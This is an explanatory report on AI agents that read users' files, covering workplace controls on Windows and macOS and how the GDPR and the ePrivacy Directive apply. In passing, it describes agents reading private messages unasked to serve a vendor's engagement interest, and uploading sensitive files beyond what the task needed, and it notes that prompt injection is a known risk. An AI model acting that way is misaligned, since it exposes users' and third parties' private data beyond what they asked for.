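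There is strong evidence that criticism led Microsoft to change Recall. Beaumont's post was circulating by 1 June 2024, when Willison (2024) linked to it in *1st June 2024*. Six days later, Microsoft announced that Recall would be opt-in, with added encryption and a Windows Hello check. Each change addressed a specific complaint. Willison welcomed the changes in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* as a response to widespread criticism, and Microsoft later said it had "listened to feedback".

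Microsoft was also under other pressure in the same direction. Nadella had told all staff in May to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, and the ICO was asking questions. But neither had stopped Microsoft from preparing to ship Recall in mid-June with a plain-text database and switched on by default.

Criticism changed how Recall stores its data more than what it collects. For people who turn it on, Recall still takes a screenshot every few seconds, and its filter for sensitive information still misses some. The law firm Shoosmiths, in *A total Recall for data protection* (May 2025), credited Microsoft with working hard on the security concerns. If Windows Central's sources are right that Microsoft now considers Recall a failure, that work did not make people want it.

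Microsoft's response to the November 2025 backlash against agents is harder to interpret. Windows Central reported in January 2026 that the company was reviewing the Copilot buttons in apps such as Notepad and Paint and had paused work on new ones, but that work on the agent workspace was continuing as planned. Microsoft was therefore willing to cut back on the visible features that annoyed people, while keeping the part that gives agents access to files. The consent prompts it added in December 2025 may or may not have been a response to the critics.

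The response was milder partly because the agent design had fewer obvious faults. It was off by default and gave agents their own accounts from the beginning. Microsoft may have learned this from Recall, although it has not said so.

The critics in 2025 also had less evidence than Recall's critics. Beaumont and Hagenah could demonstrate a theft on working software less than three weeks before Recall's release, so Microsoft had to either fix it or ship software known to be broken. Much of the anger in 2025 was about the idea of an "agentic OS", and a company can answer that by removing a few buttons. A complaint about a particular permission, such as the one that grants access to all six personal folders together, would be harder to deflect.

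## How can organisations control agents on work computers?

On employer-managed PCs, Recall is unavailable by default and employees can't turn it on themselves. If administrators make it available, each employee still has to opt in, according to Microsoft's documentation of its Windows AI policies. No comparable rule covers every agent that can open files, so employers have to combine several controls.

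### An employee turns on an agent

Suppose a consulting firm manages an employee's Windows laptop, and the Downloads folder contains signed client contracts and a payroll export, a plain CSV file of names, salaries and bank details. The employee installs a consumer agent, signs in with a personal account and asks the agent to tidy the folder.

The agent runs under the employee's account, so Windows lets it open every file in the folder without a prompt. To identify each file, the agent sends the text to a model on its maker's servers. This includes the text of the payroll file, which the employee may have forgotten is there.

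| Control | What it does in this case | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Device management | Blocks the agent if a rule covers it | A list of installed programs |
| Separate agent identity | Nothing, because the agent uses the employee's account | None; any record of file activity is in the employee's name |
| Sensitivity labels | Keep the agent from reading a contract directly if the label also encrypts it | Little, unless the agent tries to open an encrypted file |
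| Data-loss prevention | Can stop uploads through a browser or by listed programs, but may miss the agent's own connection | A record of some file activity, and an alert if a rule matched |
| Connector allow-list | Nothing, because the agent reads the folder directly | None |
| Network controls | Block the agent's servers if the firm has listed them | The time, destination and size of each transfer |
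| File auditing | Doesn't prevent access | Each file opened, but only if the firm turned on auditing for that folder beforehand |

Without file auditing, the firm can probably show that the agent ran and sent data, but not whether it read a particular file, such as the payroll. The best record may be the chat history in the employee's personal account, which the firm has no right to open. This is a problem because data protection law may require the firm to tell clients or staff what leaked.

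### Blocking agents on Windows

Organisations can set rules for their computers from one place with a device management service such as Microsoft's Intune. One Intune policy can force the agent workspace on, force it off or leave the choice to the user, which is the default. The policy works on the Enterprise and Education editions of Windows but not on Pro, which many small firms use, and Microsoft lists it only for test versions.

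A policy that forces the workspace off stops agents that depend on it, such as Copilot Actions. It does not affect the consultant's agent, which runs as an ordinary program. A firm that uses only this policy would therefore block the agents that Windows confines but still allow unconfined ones to run.

Removing Copilot is also complicated. Desai's *Disable Copilot on Windows 11 using Intune and GPO* notes that Microsoft has deprecated the earlier Intune policy for turning it off. The newer policy uninstalls the consumer Copilot app only if the PC also has Microsoft 365 Copilot, the user didn't install the consumer app, and nobody has opened it in the last 28 days. The policy therefore doesn't remove the app for employees who use it every week, and other employees can reinstall it after it is removed.

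Microsoft (2026) announced in May that its security software, Defender, and Intune would find and block common ways of running OpenClaw, an agent that employees can install themselves, on Windows PCs. Defender can detect many other agents. Microsoft's June list, which predates Muse, included Claude Code and the ChatGPT and Claude desktop apps. However, the preview of Microsoft's Shadow AI page could block only OpenClaw, and only on Windows devices enrolled in Intune. Mhungu (2026) wrote in *Data Security & AI Report* in July that most security teams can't see local agents.

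OpenClaw is hard to block because it runs on general-purpose tools. Microsoft's recommended settings restrict two of them, Node.js and the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which many developers need. According to *New Local AI Agent Security Baseline in MS Intune*, Microsoft warns that the settings may miss some ways of running an agent and may disrupt legitimate software.

A stricter approach is to let only approved programs run. This would stop the consultant's agent even if nobody at the firm had heard of it. This approach takes more work because someone has to approve each new program, and it doesn't cover an agent that runs on a website. An approved program can also become an agent through an update, as ChatGPT's Mac app did in July.

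### Privacy profiles on the Mac

Administrators can deploy a privacy profile that sets permissions for particular apps on a Mac. The profile can grant or deny an app Full Disk Access, or access to Documents, Desktop or Downloads separately. If two profiles conflict, macOS applies the more restrictive one. Administrators can deny an app access to screen recording but can't grant it on the user's behalf.

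With such a profile, a firm could keep a particular agent out of Downloads without changing anything else on the Mac. But the administrator has to identify the app by its digital signature and either its name or its location. A profile can't deny access to all agents as a group, so the firm needs to know which ones its employees use.

macOS 27 adds a way to allow or block programs before they start. Under Apple's *AppSettings*, an administrator can block everything signed with one developer's identifier. Blocking Meta's identifier would cover future Meta agents, but it would also block any other Mac app signed with it, which might include WhatsApp. Administrators can instead name a single app.

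Apple has also given employees more control over the accessibility permission. Employers used to grant it silently through a profile, often to security software. Apple's *WWDC26 app management updates*, a guide to test versions of macOS 27, announced that this would end. An employer can now suggest permissions in a single prompt, which shows the employer's name and reasons and has "Allow" already selected. The employee can click "Not Now" or change the settings later.

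Some software that guards against leaks depends on accessibility access, the same permission that many agents use. Microsoft's *Prepare for the macOS Golden Gate (version 27) accessibility permission change* (2026) explains that its data-loss software needs this permission to tell which websites, apps and files are involved when someone uploads data. If an employee turns the permission off, the software treats Safari, Chrome and Firefox as forbidden browsers and applies its upload rules whatever the website. Microsoft's own browser, Edge, still works normally. Microsoft expects more false alarms, but the precaution is sensible because it stops employees from bypassing the rules by turning the permission off.

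Support for accessibility profiles changed between test versions. In *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one team found that beta 5 accepted its old profile but ignored the accessibility setting. An audit would have shown the profile as active even though the security software lacked accessibility permission. Full Disk Access settings in the same profile still worked. After beta 6, another developer reported that accessibility profiles worked again, although users could turn the permission off. An Apple engineer said this was expected: "We really want the user to be in control here."

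Apple's position makes sense for such an intrusive permission, since the same setting would let an employer's software read an employee's private messages. But it means employers can no longer assume that their monitoring is running. They have to check each Mac, and will probably have to check again with macOS 27.3, which splits the permission in two. Some administrators still saw unexpected prompts after macOS 27 came out in September, according to replies to *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5 device control* (dmccluskey, 2026).

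### Agent identities and employees who leave

Windows agent accounts give an agent its own identity on one PC. Microsoft's Entra, the directory where many organisations keep staff accounts, does the same across a company's cloud services. Administrators can filter sign-in records to show only agents, as Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes.

In October 2025, Microsoft listed Entra support for Windows agent accounts as "coming soon". Until that support arrives, a company can't count on managing an agent on a laptop the way it manages one in the cloud. Microsoft also lists a known issue on some company PCs, where the profiles Intune creates for agent accounts remain after the agent closes.

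In Entra, every agent identity must have a sponsor, a person who decides whether the agent is still needed but doesn't have to run it. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) describes the sponsor as the person responsible for the agent.

When a sponsor leaves the company, Entra automatically makes the sponsor's manager responsible for the agent, which keeps its access. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that this transfer happens silently unless the company sets up notifications. A manager could become responsible for an agent they have never heard of. According to judeper's *Entra Agent ID*, the notifications were still in preview after Entra's agent identities became generally available in spring 2026, and the system requires an Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7 licence. It would be safer to suspend the agent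 until the new sponsor confirms that someone still needs it.

None of this applies to the consultant's agent, which the firm never registered. If the consultant linked it to a work mailbox, closing the mailbox and cancelling its active sessions should end that access. But the agent's memory may still hold summaries of the contracts in the former employee's own account, and wiping the laptop doesn't delete them. The firm can ask the former employee to delete the summaries, but it usually can't check whether they did.

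### Labels and data-loss prevention

A sensitivity label marks a file as "Confidential", for example, and can encrypt it. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software applies rules to sensitive data, such as a rule that blocks uploads. Microsoft sells both as part of Purview.

Until 2026, Microsoft Purview's data loss prevention (DLP) rules for labelled files kept Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing a contract in SharePoint or OneDrive, but not a copy in the Downloads folder. Microsoft announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) that the rules would cover every storage location, including local drives. It expected to finish the change in June, according to Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026).

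The extension covers only labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, not a contract saved as a PDF or the payroll CSV. It also applies only to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft announced similar rules for Cowork, its agent for longer office tasks, but still listed them as in development in September (Microsoft, 2026). Nothing requires the consultant's consumer agent to check Purview rules.

A company that relies on an AI service to enforce its rules needs that service to work correctly. Windows Report's *New DLP Update Stops Copilot From Reading Sensitive Office Files* reports that a bug let Microsoft 365 Copilot summarise confidential emails. Encryption offers firmer protection because a program without the key can't read the file. But an agent that can operate Word could open an encrypted contract using the employee's account and read it from the screen.

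Data loss prevention (DLP) software on the computer itself can cover other companies' AI tools. Microsoft's *Deploy Endpoint and Browser DLP Policies for AI Data Locations* describes rules that stop employees from pasting or uploading sensitive content to AI websites. These rules work best when a person uses a browser. An agent can read a file and send its text over its own connection without pasting or uploading it in a browser, so administrators may have to add the program to a restricted list.

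DLP software can catch some sensitive data that nobody has labelled, although IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* states that it can't. The software can look for recognisable patterns, such as card or bank account numbers, so it could catch the payroll export. A client contract is harder to recognise because it may contain only ordinary prose, so catching it depends on someone having labelled it.

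Agents also expose files that a company has shared too widely. A salary review in a folder open to all staff may go unnoticed for years because nobody knows where to look, but an agent that searches everything its user can open will find it. IDM cites a Gartner survey of IT leaders in which 40% of organisations had delayed Copilot by three months or more because of such oversharing. Correcting the sharing permissions solves the problem and also protects the files from curious employees, while DLP rules make up for only some of the mistakes.

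### Connectors and networks

A connector allow-list names the data sources that an agent may use. A firm could approve a connector for calendars and refuse one for the payroll system. Microsoft's Windows policies offer less precise control, because they turn connectors on or off as a group, with a separate setting for remote ones. They can also set a general level of restriction. Like the workspace policy, they are for test versions of Windows and don't work on the Pro edition.

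An allow-list works well for an agent that has no other way to get at the data, but it does little to restrict one that can open the Downloads folder itself or run commands.

A network control can block connections to an AI company's servers or allow and record them, but it can't read their encrypted contents. Microsoft's Defender can now inspect some agents' traffic for signs of attack. Appel notes in *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* that Defender covers only listed agents and can't inspect those using certain connection methods, including the newer web protocol HTTP/3. An agent could therefore escape inspection just because its developer updated how it connects.

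Office firewalls have another gap when employees take their laptops home. Unless the firm routes all laptop traffic through its own network, the consultant's agent can send the contracts over the home Wi-Fi.

### Logs as evidence

To be good evidence, a log of what an agent did has to reveal whether anyone changed it later. A common method is to store a hash with each entry. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing the data changes the code. If H is the hash function, the code for entry n is

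hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Because each code depends on the previous one, deleting the line about the payroll file breaks every code after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the company also needs to keep a recent code where neither the agent nor the employee can alter it.

A chain of codes linking the entries makes a log tamper-evident, but it can't show that the log is complete. If the agent never recorded opening the payroll file, the chain will still be intact. The operating system should therefore record file access itself instead of relying on the agent's log.

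A detailed log of an agent's actions can expose salaries and contract terms, so only a few people should have access to it, and a company might decide to delete logs after 90 days. But if a client threatens to sue over a leaked contract, the company normally has to keep the relevant records and may have to hand them to the other side. Before any dispute begins, the company needs to have a way to stop automatic deletion.

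A firm may have no control over records in employees' personal accounts. In 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise, and the duty to keep new conversations ended that September. An employee who pasted a contract into a personal account and then deleted the chat could not have known that a copy would remain.

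For lawyers, doctors and others with a duty of secrecy, disclosing confidential information to the AI company can breach that duty even if nobody misuses the data. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into AI tools that learn from users' input, and that a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. German law makes it a crime for such professionals to reveal secrets, but lets them use outside service providers whom they bind to secrecy. An employer can negotiate a promise of secrecy in a business contract, but an employee who accepts a consumer agent's terms almost certainly hasn't obtained one.

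### Personal devices and personal accounts

An employer has much less power over a computer that belongs to the employee. Apple's new app-blocking rules work only on supervised devices, which the organisation normally owns. If a consultant downloads the contracts to a family Mac, almost none of the controls described above apply to them.

Organisations can control agents better on phones than on computers. Android can keep work apps in a separate work profile, so an agent in the personal part of the phone can't open work files. But an agent with notification access can also read notifications from the work profile unless the employer restricts it. Muse retrieved Signal messages through the same permission.

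The most reliable way to protect work files from agents on personal computers is to keep the files off those computers. An employer can let staff view documents in a browser or on a remote desktop but not download them. An agent that records the screen can still read whatever the employee opens, but it can't read the rest of the folder.

A personal AI account on a work computer is harder to spot, because the firm may have approved the same product. If the firm pays for ChatGPT and an employee signs in with a private account, the program looks the same, but the firm's contract and retention settings don't apply. Apple's *What's new for enterprise in macOS Tahoe 26* describes new settings for the outside AI services that Apple's systems can use. Microsoft's Intune release notes list two, which control whether people can sign in and which company workspaces they may use. These settings should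 help with AI that people reach through Apple's own features, but may not cover an app that the employee installs separately.

### Bans and approvals

In March 2024, the US House of Representatives banned its staff from using the commercial version of Copilot and removed it from House Windows devices. The House's Office of Cybersecurity had found a risk of "leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services", according to a notice that Axios obtained. Officials said they would assess a government version when Microsoft released one. In September 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson announced a Copilot pilot for up to 6,000 staff, with stronger data protections.

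The House had objected to where Copilot sent its data, and it reconsidered when Microsoft offered different terms. It banned Copilot before Copilot could work on local files, so the ban isn't evidence of the House's view of that feature.

Other public bodies have acted to stop data leaving the device. A US Defense Department rule for macOS 26 requires administrators to disable Apple Intelligence features that use off-device AI because of "a data loss risk", according to Tenable's *The macOS system must disable Apple Intelligence Writing Tools*. In February 2026, Politico reported that the European Parliament had turned off built-in AI features on work devices while it assessed how much data they sent to outside companies. In March, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, against installing OpenClaw on office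 computers.

Some governments have instead let staff use AI assistants. Britain gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for a three-month trial in late 2024, and participants estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. People are poor judges of how much time they save, and the trial did not test an always-on agent with access to personal folders.

The usual argument against bans is that employees will use AI anyway, on tools their employer can't see. Much of the research behind this argument comes from companies that sell monitoring software. The University of Melbourne led a more independent survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025, although its partner, the consulting firm KPMG, sells AI advice. Almost half of employees who used AI at work admitted to using it against their employer's rules, and 57% had hidden their use.

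These figures show that a written policy alone doesn't control much. They don't show that bans cause secret use, because people also break rules at companies that allow AI. The figures also cover AI tools in general, and a ban that a company enforces on its own laptops should work better against file agents than against chatbots. An employee determined to use a chatbot can type questions into a phone, but an agent that tidies the Downloads folder has to run on the computer that holds the files or receive copies of them.

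Banning agents is better where one leak would do serious harm and the agent would save little time, as with payroll staff or lawyers handling a criminal case. Elsewhere, a ban that leaves people with tedious work and no approved tool gives them a reason to email files to themselves. In those cases, allowing agents within limits is probably safer, provided the company can enforce the limits.

According to Microsoft's setup instructions for the preview of Scout, its agent for businesses, employees may be unable to sign in until an administrator enables Scout on their devices, and the administrator can begin with a small pilot group. A firm could start by giving that group a project folder without payroll data or client secrets, requiring approval before the agent sends anything, and blocking other agents on the same laptops.

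For the consultant, the cheapest safeguard would be to keep fewer payroll files on the computer, which has little to do with AI. If the payroll system had shown its reports on screen instead of exporting them, or the firm had deleted exports from Downloads after a week, the agent would have had much less to find.

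## What do European and British privacy laws require?

The main privacy law in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU, and the two are still similar. Both cover almost anything a company does with personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. This includes reading a file that contains personal data, even if the company deletes its copy a second later.

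Suppose Ruth keeps personal letters in a folder on her home computer. Her friend Tom emailed her a hospital letter about his diagnosis so she could help him understand it, and she saved it there. Ruth asks an agent to sort the folder, and the agent sends the text of every letter, including Tom's, to a model on its vendor's servers.

### Who is responsible for Tom's letter?

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and has fewer duties.

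Ruth chose to have the folder sorted, which would normally make her a controller. But the GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". The EU's Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly. It refused the exemption in 2003 to a Swedish woman who had written about fellow parish workers on a public web page, and in 2014 to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street. Ruth has not published anything or filmed anyone, so the exemption probably covers her. It would not cover her if she also ran a business from the same folder.

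The vendor cannot rely on Ruth's exemption, because under the GDPR's preamble the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that "provide the means" for household activities. Whether the vendor is a controller or a processor depends on what it does with the letter, regardless of how it describes itself in its terms of service.

| What happens to the letter | Who decides the purpose | The vendor's likely role |
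|---|---|---|
| A cloud model reads it to sort the folder | Ruth | Open to argument |
| The vendor keeps the text to improve its product | The vendor | Controller |
| The vendor trains a model on it | The vendor | Controller |
| The agent reads it unasked and suggests sending Tom flowers | Mostly the vendor | Probably controller |
| A model on Ruth's computer reads it and nothing leaves | Ruth | Probably neither |

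For most agents used at home, the vendor is more likely to be a controller than a processor. A vendor could argue that it sorts the folder as a processor, because Ruth picked both the task and the files, but a processor may choose only the technical details. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national regulators agree common positions, the controller decides matters such as how long to keep data and who may see it. Ruth cannot negotiate either with an AI company. Vendors of consumer AI services also commonly describe themselves as controllers in their privacy policies.

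If the vendor were only a processor working for an exempt user, it would still have to keep Tom's letter secure, but nobody would have to justify reading it or tell him about it.

### Finding a legal basis

A controller needs one of six legal bases to use personal data. Three of them could apply to an agent.

- A contract covers what a company must do to provide a service to the person the data is about. Ruth has a contract with the vendor, but Tom does not.
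- Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it must come from the person concerned. Ruth cannot give it for Tom.
- Legitimate interests allow a company to use data that it needs for a reasonable purpose, unless the person's own interests outweigh that purpose.

Legitimate interests might well cover a letter in which Tom describes his holiday, especially if the vendor deletes the text after sorting it. But the hospital letter contains health data, one of the "special categories" that the GDPR bans companies from using unless a further exception applies. Legitimate interests are not among those exceptions, most of which concern matters such as medical care, legal claims or information the person has made public. The obvious exception for an agent is explicit consent, but nobody has asked Tom for his.

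The hospital letter could also bring the rest of the folder under the ban on processing sensitive data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice ruled that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk without separating them, the ban covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item.

Applied strictly, this reasoning would also cause trouble for ordinary webmail, which suggests that it needs some limit. Vendors can point to a 2019 ruling on search engines, in which the court applied the ban only within a search engine's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice meant when someone asked it to remove a link. An agent's vendor likewise can't know what a folder contains until its model reads it. But the model is meant to interpret what it reads, so the vendor could design the agent to stop when it recognises a medical letter.

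The EDPB has discouraged companies from assuming that such arguments will always work. According to Europrivacy, it said in guidelines open for comment until 30 October 2026 that the rules on special categories of data have no general exemption and that each case needs its own assessment.

The vendor can more easily justify processing Ruth's own letters, because it can rely on its contract with her or on her consent. But approving a Windows or macOS permission prompt does not amount to consent under the GDPR, because the prompt does not explain what the vendor will do with the text. The vendor must explain that itself. The evidence that many people approve prompts without reading them also makes it harder to show that users were informed. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Claude Cowork would have had difficulty meeting that rule when Michael and Roesner tested it, because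 it had no setting for revoking access to a folder.

### What the vendor must do with the folder

A controller must collect data for a specific purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. If Ruth asked only for sorting, the vendor can't treat her request as permission to train a model. The rule is harder to apply to an agent with a vague job such as "help me stay organised". Minssen argues in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that agents with open-ended goals challenge privacy laws that depend on assumptions about consent and purpose.

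| Other duties | What they mean for Ruth's folder |
|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Read and keep no more than the sorting requires |
| Protection by design and by default | Start with narrow access and let Ruth widen it |
| Security | Protect the letters in proportion to the risk |
| Impact assessment | Analyse the dangers before launch if people face a high risk |
| Access and erasure | Give people a copy of their data, or delete it, when the law entitles them to ask |
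| Transfers abroad | Keep the data protected if it goes to a country with weaker laws |

Data minimisation is hard to apply because an agent often has to open a file to find out whether it is relevant. The vendor can still have the agent check file names and dates first, and delete the text it has read from any file that turns out to be irrelevant.

The GDPR's rule on design and defaults binds controllers, but its preamble only encourages software makers to take data protection into account. If Ruth uses a non-Microsoft agent on Windows, the company behind the agent has to justify how much it reads, but Microsoft may have no GDPR duty to offer an option narrower than access to all six known folders.

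Security duties apply to processors as well as controllers. Vendors can hardly call prompt injection unforeseeable now that researchers such as Chen and colleagues have published how often attacks on leading agents succeed. The GDPR does not require perfect security, but a vendor that gave its agent unnecessary access to email would find a leak hard to defend.

The law gives Tom strong rights, but they are difficult to use. A company that gets a person's data from someone else must normally tell that person within a month. It doesn't have to if this would take disproportionate effort, which a vendor that knows Ruth's account but not Tom's address would probably claim. Tom can also ask the vendor to send him a copy of his data or delete it, but he first has to find out that the vendor has it. Even then, the vendor might have to search Ruth's files to find his data.

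Erasure becomes much harder if the vendor has trained a model on the letter. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It also said that regulators could order a company to delete a model it had built unlawfully.

Many American companies rely on the EU–US Data Privacy Framework to receive personal data from the EU, which treats companies that have joined as offering adequate protection. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed. Other companies generally use standard contract clauses and have to check whether the destination country's laws undermine them. Britain has its own data transfer arrangement with the United States.

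The maximum fine for violating the main principles, people's rights or the rules on transferring data abroad is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For security or design failures, it is €10 million or 2%. The British limits are £17.5 million or 4%, and £8.7 million or 2%. For a company with a turnover of €150 billion, 4% is €6 billion. No regulator has imposed a fine that large, but Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 over data transfers to the United States.

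### The same letter on a work laptop

Suppose Ruth is a case worker at a housing charity, and Tom's hospital letter is on her work laptop because he is a client. The household exemption no longer applies. The charity is the controller because it decides why its staff handle clients' letters.

If the charity supplies the agent under a business contract, the vendor will usually be the charity's processor. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, takes this view of services providing "agentic functionality", according to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, but stresses that each case needs its own analysis. The AEPD's guidance is for organisations that use agents, so it doesn't settle the vendor's role in Ruth's home.

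The contract must require the vendor to act only on the charity's instructions, require confidentiality and state what happens to the data when the service ends. The charity also needs its own legal basis for handling Tom's health data. If using the agent sends data to new recipients or abroad, the charity must tell the people concerned.

The charity can rarely rely on its employees' consent to let an agent read the files they keep at work, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse an employer. It would normally need another legal basis, such as legitimate interests. It should also keep the agent away from private files that staff have saved on their laptops, which the charity has little reason to read.

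If Ruth instead installs a consumer agent without permission, the charity may have suffered a personal data breach. If so, it must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the clients. Without a record of which files the agent opened, the charity will have trouble showing that the risk was low.

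### Article 5(3): access to a person's device

A second EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects the user's device. Article 5(3) requires the user's consent before anyone stores information on their computer or phone, or accesses information already there. This rule is the reason for cookie banners, but it also covers a folder of letters, and even information that isn't personal.

Under EDPB guidelines from 2024, software that sends information from the device back to a company counts as gaining access to that information, even if it processes the information locally first. Article 5(3) therefore almost certainly covers an agent that sends Ruth's letters to a cloud model, but probably not one that reads them with a local model and sends nothing back.

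The directive makes an exception for access that is "strictly necessary" to provide a service the user has "explicitly requested". When Ruth asks an agent to sort a folder, the agent has to read the folder, so the exception should apply. It is less clear whether the exception covers an always-on agent that reads files in the background.

Vendors can reasonably argue that one request can cover an agent's later actions. Someone may want a service because it works unprompted, such as one that files each new letter as it arrives. Article 5(3) does not require a new request each time, and asking before each letter would add to approval fatigue without giving Ruth any new information.

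On the other hand, installing an assistant is not an explicit request for it to read everything. A vendor might index a whole disk to speed up future answers, but that is a convenience, since the agent could search when Ruth asks for something. Reading files to make unrequested suggestions is even harder to justify. If an agent reads private messages to find a reason to start a conversation, as Muse may have done, the access serves the vendor's interest in keeping people engaged at least as much as it serves the user.

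The exception therefore seems to cover a standing instruction for a named folder, but not general permission to look around for something useful. A vendor that wants that broader permission needs proper consent. The exception doesn't cover training a model in either case, because the agent can sort letters without that training. Even where the exception applies, the vendor needs a legal basis under the GDPR for processing Tom's data.

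Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its EU headquarters takes the lead. For many American technology companies, that country is Ireland. The ePrivacy Directive has no such arrangement, so other national regulators can act alone. France's regulator, for example, fined Google €325 million in September 2025 over cookies and advertisements in Gmail.

Britain applies a similar rule through its Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations. A 2025 act raised the maximum fine to match the UK GDPR's. It also added exceptions for purposes such as collecting statistics about website use, but none of them was written with file agents in mind.

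### EU proposals to change these rules

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, it would create an exception to Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive. The proposal would move the rules on personal data stored on devices into the GDPR and leave other information under the directive. The new rules would still have an exception for services that a user requests, so the dispute over whether it covers background reading would continue under the GDPR.

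Another part of the Commission's proposal, which could matter more to Tom, would allow some sensitive data to remain in an AI system if the developer had tried to keep it out and could not easily remove it. This might help a company whose training data contained a few medical records, but it is poorly suited to an agent that opens a hospital letter because the letter is in the folder it was told to sort.

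The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament must both agree on the final text. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a first Council compromise in March because it removed several of the changes EDRi considered most dangerous (*The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). But EDRi said the provisions on AI development and access to devices remained unresolved, and it still wanted lawmakers to reject the whole package. By late May, the Council was considering a revised text (Council of the EU, 2026).

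The Council's paper of 18 June dropped a plan to replace cookie banners with an automatic signal from the browser. PPC Land reported that the Parliament had not yet taken a position. According to a progress report from the Council of the EU (2026), the EU's leaders called in March for agreement on all pending packages of this kind before the end of 2026. Article 5(3) applies in its present form until a new law takes effect.

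### What regulators have said about agents

Regulators have published a good deal about agents since the start of 2026, mostly guidance or requests for information. Britain's ICO, now formally the Information Commission, published a report on agents in January. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes the report's central point, that "AI agency" does not remove human, "and therefore organisational, responsibility" for data. The ICO also recognised that agents make it harder to tell controllers from processors. Inside Privacy notes that the ICO explicitly said the report was not guidance.

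Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) published the first detailed guidance in February. Its 71-page *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) explains how organisations should manage the data protection issues that agents raise.

In October the ICO issued a call for evidence that set out its current reading of the law. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the call covers six themes, including security, transparency and who counts as a controller. The call is not binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO would take into account when it enforces the law. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) lists some of the evidence the ICO wants, such as separate sessions for agents and tamper-evident logs. Windows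 already gives some agents their own sessions, but Microsoft has been much less specific about tamper-evident logs.

The ICO also belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), alongside Britain's competition, financial and communications regulators. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, explains how existing law applies to personal agents. In November the four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect of companies that launch these agents (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

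Talks with individual companies have produced more concrete results. On 8 October the ICO announced that ten AI developers had changed how they handle data. It also warned makers of agents that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

Before Muse launched in Britain in November, the ICO told Meta that users and the wider public must be able to "meaningfully understand and control" how Muse uses their data (*Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting, which lets the ICO see problems as they appear but does not mean the ICO has approved the product. The ICO stressed that Meta remains responsible for complying with the law.

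Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) went further on 4 December, when it objected to several companies' plans to train their models on data that agents took from private messages. The DPC (2026) called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users", said that it did not comply with the GDPR, and obtained commitments that it would not happen. The DPC also raised Tom's problem, noting that people who write to someone with an agent are unlikely to know that the agent may read their messages.

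The DPC did not name the companies, and the statement covers only training. It does not address the harder question of whether an agent may read such messages to help its user. It is also unclear whether the commitments would protect a letter that arrived by email but is now saved in a folder.

European regulators do not appear to have made a formal decision yet about an agent's access to files. Their AI decisions have mostly concerned chatbots. Italy's regulator, for example, ordered restrictions on the Chinese service DeepSeek in January 2025 and later that year announced a €5 million fine for the developer of Replika, a companion chatbot. More cases about agents are likely. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of its work with AI developers. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*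 that the regulator expects agents to feature more often. The ICO plans to publish dedicated guidance on agents in 2026/27.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products and leaves the GDPR in place. It adds fairly little for an agent that sorts letters at home. Ruth has no duties under it, because its rules for people who use AI exclude personal, non-professional activity.

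Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and protect the models against attack. These duties concern the model and do not determine which folders an agent may open.

The Act also requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This could matter if Ruth's agent exchanges messages with Tom. He would learn that he was talking to an AI system, but not that it had read his hospital letter.

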